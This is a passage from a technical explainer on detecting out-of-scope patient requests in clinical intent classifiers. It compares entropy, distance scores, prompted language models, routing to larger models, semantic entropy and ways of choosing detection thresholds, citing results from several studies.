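The invented classifier above fails because of a single word. Zhang and colleagues tested whether shared words also explain a real classifier's errors. They looked at the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most, such as bill due dates and bill balances, where the most common shared word was "bill". They then masked the five most frequent shared words in each pair and ran the classifier again.

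Most of the pairs were still confused after words were masked. RoBERTa assigned "i'd ___ to make my ___ ___ better", a customer's masked request to improve a credit score, to "credit limit change" with a confidence of 0.86. It assigned a question about a water bill, with five words masked, to "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84.

A human reader could not identify either request from what is left, so the classifier was highly confident on very little evidence. But the experiment does not show what the classifier relied on, and a sentence full of masks is unlike anything in the training data. The errors might come from the remaining phrasing or from a tendency to assign fragments of text to particular intents. In either case, a developer cannot fix the problem by flagging ambiguous keywords. Zhang and colleagues also tried two training methods designed to push the representations of different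 intents apart, but saw no promising improvements.

Tests with withheld intents are easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a distance detector on a document classifier that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. Office memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class but were still in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar and the test counted this as an error. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A clinic that withholds a symptom must likewise remove it from the data before training the classifier, not just relabel it in the test set.

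### A comparison using a frozen language model

A more recent comparison appears to show softmax confidence failing completely on near requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, without retraining it. They compared several scores on two subject areas of CLINC150 and on Banking77, where they treated 38 intents as supported and the other 39 as out-of-scope. These are some of the AUROCs:

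| Score | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Linear readout of a hidden layer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

To catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests in Banking77, a system using softmax confidence would have had to reject 97% of the supported requests, compared with 18% for one using the linear readout.

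But the 0.468 probably has little to do with an intent classifier. *SCOPE* does not define how the researchers computed softmax confidence. They describe no intent classifier on top of Llama 2, and they list the preparation needed for this score as "None". The probabilities are therefore most likely those the model gives to the next word of text. A model can be sure or unsure of the next word for many reasons, and it had no way of knowing which 38 banking intents the service supported. An AUROC near 0.5 is what one would expect from such a score. Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence about a trained classifier, and there confidence still caught most near requests. (The table in *SCOPE* also has identical results for energy and cosine distance on Banking77, to four decimal places, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

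Unlike the other scores, the readout had the advantage of using out-of-scope examples. The researchers trained this logistic regression on Llama 2's hidden states for both in-scope and out-of-scope examples, and they also used out-of-scope examples to choose the layer. Its 0.958 shows that the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, provided examples of both are available for training.

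It is less clear whether the readout can recognise kinds of unsupported requests it has not seen. In a separate analysis in the same paper, also of a detailed Banking77 split, a linear readout had an AUROC of only 0.45, compared with 0.70 for the Mahalanobis distance. The paper does not explain the difference between this result and the 0.958 in the main comparison. The main comparison may have tested the readout on the same unsupported intents it was trained on, while the other analysis used new ones. A clinic should treat the higher figure as the best case until it has tested a readout on complaints missing from the training data.

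Balachandran found a similar gap in a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts. When the Mac hardware group was withheld from training, detectors fitted only to familiar posts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear probe trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar posts reached 0.88. The network responded differently to the unfamiliar posts, but the detectors could not identify which differences mattered because they were fitted without examples of those posts.

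Distance scores can also be more sensitive to wording than to intent. *SCOPE* used another language model to paraphrase 500 supported Banking77 requests without changing their intent. With each threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary supported requests, the Mahalanobis distance rejected essentially all of the paraphrases but only 18% of the requests with unsupported intents. *SCOPE* chose the hidden layer separately for each test, which may account for part of the contrast.

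A general language model's features may also be too coarse to separate these sentences from supported intents. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) broke the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 into interpretable features and looked for unusual sequences of features from layer to layer. Out-of-scope text was much harder to detect when it was close to in-scope text than when it was distant. Performance fell sharply on CLINC150 with the smaller of two models. They attribute this drop to many of the 150 intents activating overlapping sets of features.

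### A test with plausible medical descriptions

Evidence from medicine is scarcer. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests language models on patient descriptions that fit none of the diagnoses on a fixed list. One list had six conditions, including arthritis, asthma and jaundice, and the unsupported descriptions concerned complaints such as migraine and stomach trouble. The other list had three mouth conditions: oral cancer, mucocele (a harmless fluid-filled swelling) and atrophic glossitis (a smooth, inflamed tongue). Its unsupported complaints included loose dentures, jaw pain and bleeding gums. Experts checked that the descriptions were plausible, and the researchers left out nonsense because it is trivial to flag.

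They computed entropy in two ways. One used the probabilities that a language model gave to the option numbers in a multiple-choice question. The other replaced the direct question with simulation:

1. Pick a candidate diagnosis, at random or according to a clinician's prior belief.
2. Have the language model write a description of a patient with that diagnosis.
3. Convert this text and the real patient's description into lists of numbers, and measure how far apart they are.
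4. Keep the candidate if the distance is below a tolerance, and continue until there are 100 candidates.
5. Repeat for several rounds with a stricter tolerance, starting from the candidates that survived.

The weighted share of the final candidates with each diagnosis is its probability, from which the entropy follows. For unsupported descriptions, the entropies in bits were:

| Language model | Six conditions: options | Six conditions: simulation | Mouth: options | Mouth: simulation |
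|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Med42 (trained on medical text) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum possible | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

With the multiple-choice probabilities, the first three models had an entropy of 0.5 to 0.7 bits on descriptions of the six supported conditions, so descriptions of unsupported conditions raised entropy by a factor of less than two. In the York experiment, everyday questions raised it about twentyfold. The two studies used very different classifiers, and the prompted models were often wrong even on supported conditions, with accuracies between 45% and 71% across the four. But the mechanism predicts a smaller rise when the unsupported input is also medical.

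The groups were much further apart in simulation, where entropy rose from about 0.1 bits or less to 2.5 bits. Sharma and colleagues report average entropies for the unsupported descriptions but no AUROC or miss rate. If 2.5 bits is the mean, at most about 12% of these descriptions could have scored below 1.5 bits, even allowing for rounding.

The test was probably easier because the six conditions affect different parts of the body. A description of migraine is about equally unlike arthritis, asthma and jaundice, so no candidate has a clear advantage. But simulation compares the listed diagnoses with each other, and an unsupported joint complaint might resemble arthritis much more than any of the others. The mouth results fit this concern, since Med42 averaged only 0.9 of a possible 1.58 bits of entropy.

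The researchers also warn about errors that entropy cannot reveal. If the language model writes biased descriptions and the distance measure has the same bias, the surviving candidates all have the same wrong diagnosis. This happened with supported conditions. In a detailed check of the mouth data, all 12 errors were oral cancer cases that the method labelled as mucocele, with an average probability of 0.889 for the wrong answer. A safety monitor based on entropy would have missed most of them. Simulation also takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient, which is too long for most conversations. The main results relied on a commercial service to convert the text to numbers, an arrangement that Sharma and colleagues advise against using with real patient data.

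### Does entropy measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with cats and dogs, argue that these failures come from a mistake about what uncertainty means. A classifier estimates the probability of each intent on the assumption that one of them applies. A developer wants to know the probability that none does. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are:

P(out | x) / P(in | x) = [p(x | out) / p(x | in)] × [P(out) / P(in)]

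Here x is the utterance, and "in" and "out" stand for in-scope and out-of-scope. The term p(x | out) describes how often out-of-scope users say x, and in-scope training data contain no information about it. The 0.96 for the numb knee may even be correct if the patient is assumed to mean knee pain, headache or cough, since knee pain is the best guess of the three.

Uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found that photographs with several correct labels had high uncertainty even though they came from the same collection as the training data. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The clinical equivalent is a sentence in which a patient reports both a headache and chest pain. Li and colleagues also tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.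 On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, whether the score was entropy, confidence or energy.

Their language example is less convincing. They took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it pairs from two other datasets, and the uncertainty scores accepted more than 90% of both. But one of these datasets, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its pairs is correct if the goal is to find unsupported meanings.

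Li and colleagues also explain why the standard remedies are inadequate. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as in-scope data accumulate, even though unsupported requests do not become rarer. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection in most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over ten percentage points. In a clinic, such training could cause more errors when patients phrase ordinary complaints unusually.

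Training an extra class for everything else comes closest to testing whether an input is out of scope, but how well it works depends on the examples in that class. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

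Low entropy does not prove that an utterance is in scope, but entropy can still be useful because a score can measure the wrong quantity and still correlate with the right one. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that such methods sometimes achieve reasonable results on standard tests. The RoBERTa classifier in the first row of Zhang and colleagues' results, using softmax confidence, caught 78% of even the near out-of-scope requests. If such requests made up 100 of every 1,000 utterances, that detector would flag 78 of them, along with 135 supported requests. Unsupported requests would then make up under 3% of the utterances it accepted, compared with 10% of all utterances. Whether this reduction justifies 135 unnecessary questions depends on how much harm a missed complaint can do.

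Li, Larson and Leach (2024) report in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* that ChatGPT can cheaply write out-of-scope examples that resemble supported intents. Classifiers missed these examples more often than general out-of-scope queries, and training on them improved the detection of both kinds. A clinic could generate complaints that resemble each of its supported intents, but a clinician should check that they are out of scope.

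The choice of training examples would still matter. If the invented classifier had an extra class trained on sentences about numbness, it would give the word "numb" a large weight for that class and would probably put the sentence about the numb knee there. It would still label "My knee keeps giving way" as knee pain unless the developer had also included examples of that complaint.

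## Using a large language model as classifier or second check

A large language model has learned from general text that "numb" and "hurt" mean different things, so it may distinguish a report of a numb knee from a report of knee pain. It can replace the intent classifier or check only the utterances that a small classifier classifies with low confidence. The system can also ask it the same question several times and compute the entropy of its answers. None of these designs protects against errors that the language model makes consistently. On CLINC150, a language model caught far more out-of-scope queries than a fine-tuned classifier, but it made more errors on supported requests and took about 400 times as long.

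### Giving a language model the list of intents

Using a large language model as the classifier requires no training data. The developer writes a prompt that lists the intents and tells the model to return one of them, or "none" if nothing fits. With the "none" option, the model doesn't have to assign an intent to every utterance, as a softmax classifier does.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested the design in August 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They compared it on CLINC150 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The false-alarm rates below follow from their F1 scores:

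| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries caught | 85.6% | 58.1% | 36.4% |
| In-scope queries labelled correctly | 89.2% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| In-scope queries flagged (false alarms) | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Median time per query | 981 ms | 2.4 ms | under 0.1 ms |
| Cost per 1,000 queries | $0.25 | none | none |

RoBERTa detected out-of-scope queries with an extra class trained on 250 examples, not with entropy. It did about as well as BERT had with the same design in Larson and colleagues' experiments. It also raised almost no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught many more out-of-scope queries with few extra false alarms. Yilmaz and Toraman's entropy threshold caught 90% of out-of-scope queries with 8.0% false alarms, but the set-ups differ too much to rank the methods. A fair comparison would apply an entropy threshold to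 RoBERTa and set it to match Claude's false-alarm rate.

Claude missed 14.4% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 41.9% for RoBERTa. However, Claude gave the wrong intent to about 7.3% of in-scope queries, not counting those it wrongly flagged as out of scope, compared with 3.8% for RoBERTa. At these rates, RoBERTa would cause fewer misunderstandings overall if less than about 11% of utterances were out of scope. A clinic might still prefer Claude if a missed complaint does more harm than a confusion between two supported ones.

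A language model's accuracy also depends on how the intents are named. On ATIS, a dataset of airline enquiries, Claude reached 84.1% accuracy and RoBERTa 95.9%. ATIS has compound labels such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often returned plausible combinations that did not match the official labels. A clinic that names its intents by local conventions could have the same problem.

On the other hand, adding an intent to a large language model classifier requires only a new line in the prompt. Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on one of them. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on that set and zero on the other, because it had no outputs for those intents. Claude scored about 94% on each set. A clinic that adds a symptom would still have to repeat its tests, since a longer list can change how the model handles the existing intents.

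To test the effect of noisy speech, the researchers also converted 120 queries to synthetic speech, added white noise, and transcribed the result with Whisper, a speech recogniser. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the transcripts had an average word error rate of 28.9%. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, and the word-frequency classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. RoBERTa was not part of this test, so the result does not show that a language model copes with noise better than a fine-tuned encoder.

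Evidence from real conversations is less favourable, though older. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested seven language models on six datasets of customer queries. Mistral Large caught the most out-of-scope queries, 64% on average. Claude 3 Haiku caught 74% of those sent to a mattress retailer's chatbot but only two of 56 in a set of product questions.

In a controlled experiment, Arora and colleagues merged narrow intents into broader ones and varied the number of intents in the list. Broader intents and longer lists both made out-of-scope detection worse, more so for the language models than for a small classifier. A specific intent such as "reports knee pain" may therefore be safer than "reports a joint problem". But their lists had at most five intents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 later did well with 150, so newer models may be less sensitive to list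 length.

Rodrigues and Vas tested only one language model and expect larger ones to produce different results. Stronger 2026 models will probably do better on CLINC150, but its queries are not medical. Sharma and colleagues' tests with unsupported medical conditions, described in the previous section, are closer to what a clinic would face.

A prompted model also returns a label without a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust if it misses too many complaints. Arora and colleagues obtained a score from Mistral 7B by using its internal representations:

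1. The model chooses one of the supported intents, with no option to answer "none".
2. The system compares the model's representation of the query with its representations of the training examples for that intent.
3. If the average similarity is too low, the system flags the query as out-of-scope.

On queries to a fitness-supplement retailer, this raised the share of out-of-scope queries caught from 38% to 78%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 86% to 74%. The extra step took about 300 ms. Like the readout in *SCOPE*, it requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work with most commercial services.

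### Passing uncertain utterances to a larger model

A small classifier can handle most utterances and call the language model only when its own uncertainty score is high. If it calls the model for a fraction r of utterances, the average waiting time is roughly:

t = t(small) + r × t(large)

With Rodrigues and Vas's median times and r = 20%, this gives an average of about 0.2 seconds, but one patient in five still waits a full second.

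Arora and colleagues built such a system in 2024. Their small classifier, SetFit, uses a sentence encoder fine-tuned on pairs of training sentences. They also took supported requests, deleted the keywords or replaced them with random letters, and added the altered requests to the training data as out-of-scope examples. The classifier makes several passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and the system calls the language model when the passes disagree about the intent.

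| System | Average F1 on six datasets | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit alone | 0.658 | 0.03 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.736 | 2.3 s |
| Both, with 10 dropout passes | 0.696 | 1.0 s |
| Both, with 20 dropout passes | 0.697 | 1.3 s |

The paper's headline result puts the combination within about 2% of the language model's performance at about half the latency, but this result excludes one dataset whose test questions came from a different source than the training data. With that dataset included, the gap is about four points. A clinic should expect some similar mismatch between its training data and what its patients say.

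The dropout passes ran one after another at about 0.03 seconds each, so 20 of them account for nearly half of the 1.3 seconds. Entropy from a single pass would avoid most of that delay, but Arora and colleagues did not test it as a trigger.

UDRIL, published in July 2025, needs only one pass. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, designed it for a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day:

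1. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ranks the supported intents.
2. A clustering method called NNK-Means tries to rebuild DistilBERT's representation of the utterance by combining representative points learned from the training data. The remaining error is the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the system keeps DistilBERT's top intent.
4. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of the three highest-ranked intents and either picks one or declares the utterance out-of-scope.

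The score therefore measures how unfamiliar the representation is, much like the distance scores described earlier. Zaera and colleagues also tried entropy and energy in place of this score. They report similar results with some degradation but give no figures. Xu and colleagues wrongly describe UDRIL as using Monte Carlo dropout, which was Arora and colleagues' method.

They fine-tuned Llama without any out-of-scope utterances. For each training utterance, they made one example with DistilBERT's top three candidates and the correct answer, and another with three randomly chosen wrong intents and the answer "out-of-scope". Five utterances per intent were enough. But randomly chosen intents usually have little to do with the utterance. In use, Llama would see a report of a numb knee with "reports knee pain" among the candidates. The training therefore probably gives Llama little practice with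 out-of-scope utterances that resemble a known intent.

The researchers tested UDRIL on HINT3, three public datasets from live retail and gaming chatbots, and on BookData, 6,492 utterances from their own deployed system with 42 intents. These are the F1 scores with Llama before and after fine-tuning:

| Threshold | HINT3, before | HINT3, after | BookData, before | BookData, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
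| 0.15 (fewest calls to Llama) | 0.607 | 0.722 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| 0.10 | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| None (every utterance goes to Llama) | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.850 |

The deployed system got worse as it sent more utterances to a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned. Sending every utterance to the fine-tuned model was no better than sending only the uncertain ones. When every BookData utterance went to Llama, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope utterances caught from 40% to 70%, but about half of the utterances the fine-tuned model labeled out-of-scope were actually in scope.

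UDRIL can miss an out-of-scope utterance if DistilBERT's label stands without a check or if Llama accepts one of the candidates. At the 0.05 threshold, 96% of the out-of-scope utterances from the fitness-supplement chatbot reached Llama, but the system caught only 74%, so Llama caused most of the misses. The other two HINT3 datasets show the same pattern: 98% reached Llama, and the system caught 84% and 75%. At the 0.15 threshold, 30% of the fitness chatbot's out-of-scope utterances never reached Llama, so a better language model could not have caught them.

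A language model can also overrule a correct flag. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested this design on conversations with a receptionist robot in a hospital. They trained BERT five times with ten examples per intent, and flagged an utterance if the five probabilities varied too much. A language model then made the final decision on each flagged utterance. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

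| System | Out-of-scope caught (of 27) | In-scope labelled correctly (of 133) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT flags alone | 23 | 67 |
| BERT, then Llama 3 70B | 0 | 120 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 121 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 70B with a shorter list of intents | 9 | 122 |

BERT alone flagged nearly half of the in-scope utterances, too many for practical use. Llama removed those false alarms but also assigned a supported intent to every out-of-scope utterance that BERT had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy still rose from 56% to 75%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this failure. DeepSeek-R1 did better, especially when the prompt listed only the intents that BERT had identified as plausible, but it still missed two thirds of the out-of-scope utterances. The sample is small and the models are no longer current, but a clinic should still count how many correct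 flags its language model removes.

### Entropy over repeated answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally chooses each word at random according to its probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. The system asks the question N times and groups the answers. Under the rule described in *HalluScan* (2026), two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If group k contains nₖ answers, the entropy is:

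SE = −Σₖ (nₖ/N) log(nₖ/N)

Suppose that in ten answers about a sore throat, six mean a viral infection, three mean tonsillitis and one means glandular fever. The semantic entropy is then 0.90 nats. If the wording differed every time, entropy computed on the exact text would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, even if all ten meant the same thing. If the model returns only intent names, the system can count how often each name appears without grouping the answers by meaning.

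Entropy calculated from ten answers is a coarse score. It is zero if all ten agree and at least 0.33 nats otherwise. If the model has a 5% chance of giving a different answer each time, all ten will still agree about 60% of the time.

*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on 1,670 questions from the UK's specialist examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model. On 105 questions whose answers specialists had checked, the AUROC was 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity.

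The 0.97 comes from a much smaller sample, so 0.76 is the safer figure to plan with. Grouping the answers by meaning succeeded for only 30% of questions, although Penny-Dimri and colleagues still found the score useful. Unlike examination questions, a patient's first message often lacks the information needed to answer it. The study tested whether the score can be used to detect wrong answers, but not whether it can be used to detect requests outside a system's scope.

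The method has not done as well on some newer models. In September 2026, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, mostly of financial and general questions, in *From Tokens to Semantics*. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62. The main reason is that the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions it got wrong, which makes the entropy zero.

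The same thing happens with health questions. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) removed some of the symptoms from synthetic patient records, so that several diagnoses were possible. It gave one such query to five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 500 times each. The patient had acute viral pharyngitis, an inflamed throat, but in several set-ups the model answered "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, so both entropy and accuracy were zero.

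Abbasian and colleagues found the same problem with a dietary question. Llama 3.3 70B judged a food unsafe in all 500 answers, although it was safe for that patient. The researchers repeated only two queries per task, so their results cannot show how common such errors are. But these cases show that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. More samples would not have helped, because the query lacked the decisive information.

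Agreement can still help decide which cases a clinician should review. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, ran a diagnostic system five times on each of 551 simulated hospital cases and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. This consistency score had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for a score based on the model's own probabilities. The system could keep the 272 cases with high consistency and refer the other 279, which would leave three errors among the cases it kept and send 49 for review.

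On a harder set of published case reports, the AUROC fell to 0.719. Some of the remaining errors were stable and plausible, such as a diagnosis of multiple myeloma in a patient with an overactive parathyroid gland. Five runs also used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as one run.

If a service provides the model's probabilities, one answer may be enough. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o on medical licensing questions, for both entropy and the answer's probability. As with small classifiers, entropy offered little beyond the answer's probability.

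### What remains for entropy in a small classifier

Speed is the clearest advantage of a small classifier. RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds, which is imperceptible in a telephone conversation, while 5% of Claude Haiku's replies took about 1.8 seconds or more, and the system can start speaking only after that reply arrives. Computing entropy from the classifier's probabilities adds almost no time, whereas semantic entropy multiplies the number of calls to the language model. The system can make those calls in parallel, but the operator still pays for each one.

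Privacy is a weaker reason to choose a small classifier than it used to be, because large language models can also run inside the clinic, without sending patients' words to an outside company. Zhang and colleagues ran large open models locally, and the best diagnosed 90.0% of cases correctly, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.2 in the cloud. A clinic without the hardware for this would need a much smaller language model. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models with up to nine billion parameters, without training them on the task. Their average accuracy on CLINC150 was only 46.8%, though that average includes some very weak models, and the scoring counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the intent's exact name. Still, a clinic with enough training data would probably do better to fine-tune a small classifier.

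A small classifier also behaves predictably. With dropout off, it gives the same text the same entropy every time until the developer retrains it. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, and a company that hosts one may replace it with a new version. A clinic that runs the model locally controls the version but still has to limit random variation in the model's answers.

The system can also use entropy to decide when to call the larger model. A false alarm then adds about a second and a small fee instead of an unnecessary question to the patient, so the developer can let the system flag more utterances. But the language model never receives utterances with low entropy, so the system would still record the numb knee from the previous section as knee pain.

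The large language model costs $0.25 per 1,000 utterances, so saving money is a poor reason to accept that risk. If a clinic can tolerate the delay and may send the text to an outside service, it could give every utterance to both models and flag any disagreement. This would catch confident errors by the small classifier unless the language model makes the same mistake. Using entropy to decide when to call the large model is more useful where the delay matters or the text has to stay on local hardware that cannot run a large model for every utterance.

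## Setting the threshold

A safety monitor flags every utterance whose entropy is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more out-of-scope utterances but causes more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how often patients say something out of scope and how much harm each kind of error does, so one copied from a paper is unlikely to suit a clinic. Split conformal calibration can keep the average false-alarm rate within a chosen limit, but it does not limit the miss rate.

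### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose three out-of-scope utterances have entropies of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 nats, and four in-scope utterances have entropies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Threshold (nats) | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It compares each out-of-scope utterance with each in-scope one and measures how often the out-of-scope utterance scores higher, counting ties as half (*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, 2025). Here, the out-of-scope utterance scores higher in ten of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

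A developer cannot choose a threshold from that figure alone. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that barely separates in-scope from out-of-scope scores can have the same AUROC as one that leaves a wide gap. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, prefer the wide gap because a slightly misplaced threshold then adds few errors. They recommend plotting both error rates against the threshold.

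They also point out that researchers often choose a new threshold for each test set, whereas a deployed system has only one. In their experiment with image classifiers, they set one threshold per detector so that it flagged 5% of familiar images. The ODIN detector then missed 4% of the images in one unfamiliar collection, 11% in another and 51% in a third. SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier, missed between 5% and 14%. Similarly, a threshold that a clinic sets using questions about wifi may work less well when patients report unsupported symptoms.

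### Two meanings of "false positive rate at 95%"

Many papers report a figure called FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class the researchers call positive:

| Positive class | Where the threshold is | What FPR95 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | Catches 95% of out-of-scope utterances | Share of in-scope utterances flagged (false alarms) |
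| In-scope | Accepts 95% of in-scope utterances | Share of out-of-scope utterances accepted (misses) |

*What Information Matters?* (2026) treats out-of-distribution inputs as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies cite one another's results while switching between the two definitions without saying so. Even when a paper states its positive class, the way it set the threshold may remain unclear. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls out-of-distribution images positive but sets its threshold where 95% of in-distribution images are classified correctly. A developer should therefore check how the researchers set the threshold. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided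 the direction of the score is reversed along with the classes.

Denominators cause similar confusion. Alok, Gupta and Ananthakrishnan (2022), in *Design Considerations For Hypothesis Rejection Modules In Spoken Language Understanding Systems*, tested a module that rejects a smart speaker's wrong interpretations. They report a false accept rate of 4.6% and a false reject rate of 2.5%, but they divide both counts by the total number of utterances in the test set. The speaker misinterpreted 10.9% of utterances, so the module let through 42% of the wrong interpretations. A threshold on the system's confidence score alone would have let through 65%.

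### When out-of-scope utterances are rare

Suppose patients produce 1,000 utterances, 50 of which are out of scope. A detector that catches 90% of out-of-scope utterances and has a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 45 of the 50. It will also flag about 48 of the 950 in-scope utterances, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

If d is the share of out-of-scope utterances caught, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of utterances that are out of scope, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is:

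precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Out-of-scope per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 82% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row, which is why *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too good when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Precision measured on a test set such as CLINC150's, in which 18% of the queries are out of scope, will also be higher than in a clinic where such requests are rarer.

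A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 50 out-of-scope utterances, it reduces their share among accepted utterances from 5% to about 0.6%. But users may gain little from flags that are mostly wrong. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) describes this problem in speech transcripts. Few words were wrong, and their confidence scores overlapped with those of correct words, so any threshold either missed most errors or flagged many correct words. Highlighting the low-confidence words did not help users correct the transcripts more efficiently.

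False alarms also add up over a conversation. If every utterance in a ten-turn conversation is in scope and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

To bring this down to 10%, the false-alarm rate per utterance would have to be about 1%.

Errors within one conversation are probably not independent, because the same person is speaking throughout. In an extreme case, the system might wrongly flag half the utterances of one patient in ten and none from anyone else. The false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but only about 10% of conversations would contain false alarms, with an average of five in each. A developer should therefore count false alarms per conversation as well as per utterance.

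### Choosing a threshold by expected harm

Let C_M be the harm from a miss and C_F the harm from a false alarm. If m(t) and f(t) are the miss and false-alarm rates at threshold t, the expected harm per utterance is:

H(t) = π m(t) C_M + (1 − π) f(t) C_F

The best threshold is the one with the lowest total harm. Suppose a telephone symptom checker receives 50 out-of-scope utterances in every 1,000. The error rates below and the harm values are invented. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the burden of one unnecessary question, and the clinic assumes that a missed complaint does 20 units.

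| Threshold (nats) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 319 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 47.5 | 147.5 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 15% | 2 | 142.5 | 182.5 |

The middle threshold does the least harm. But if a miss were as harmful as 100 unnecessary questions, the threshold of 0.5 would be best, with a total harm of 342.5 compared with 547.5 for the middle one.

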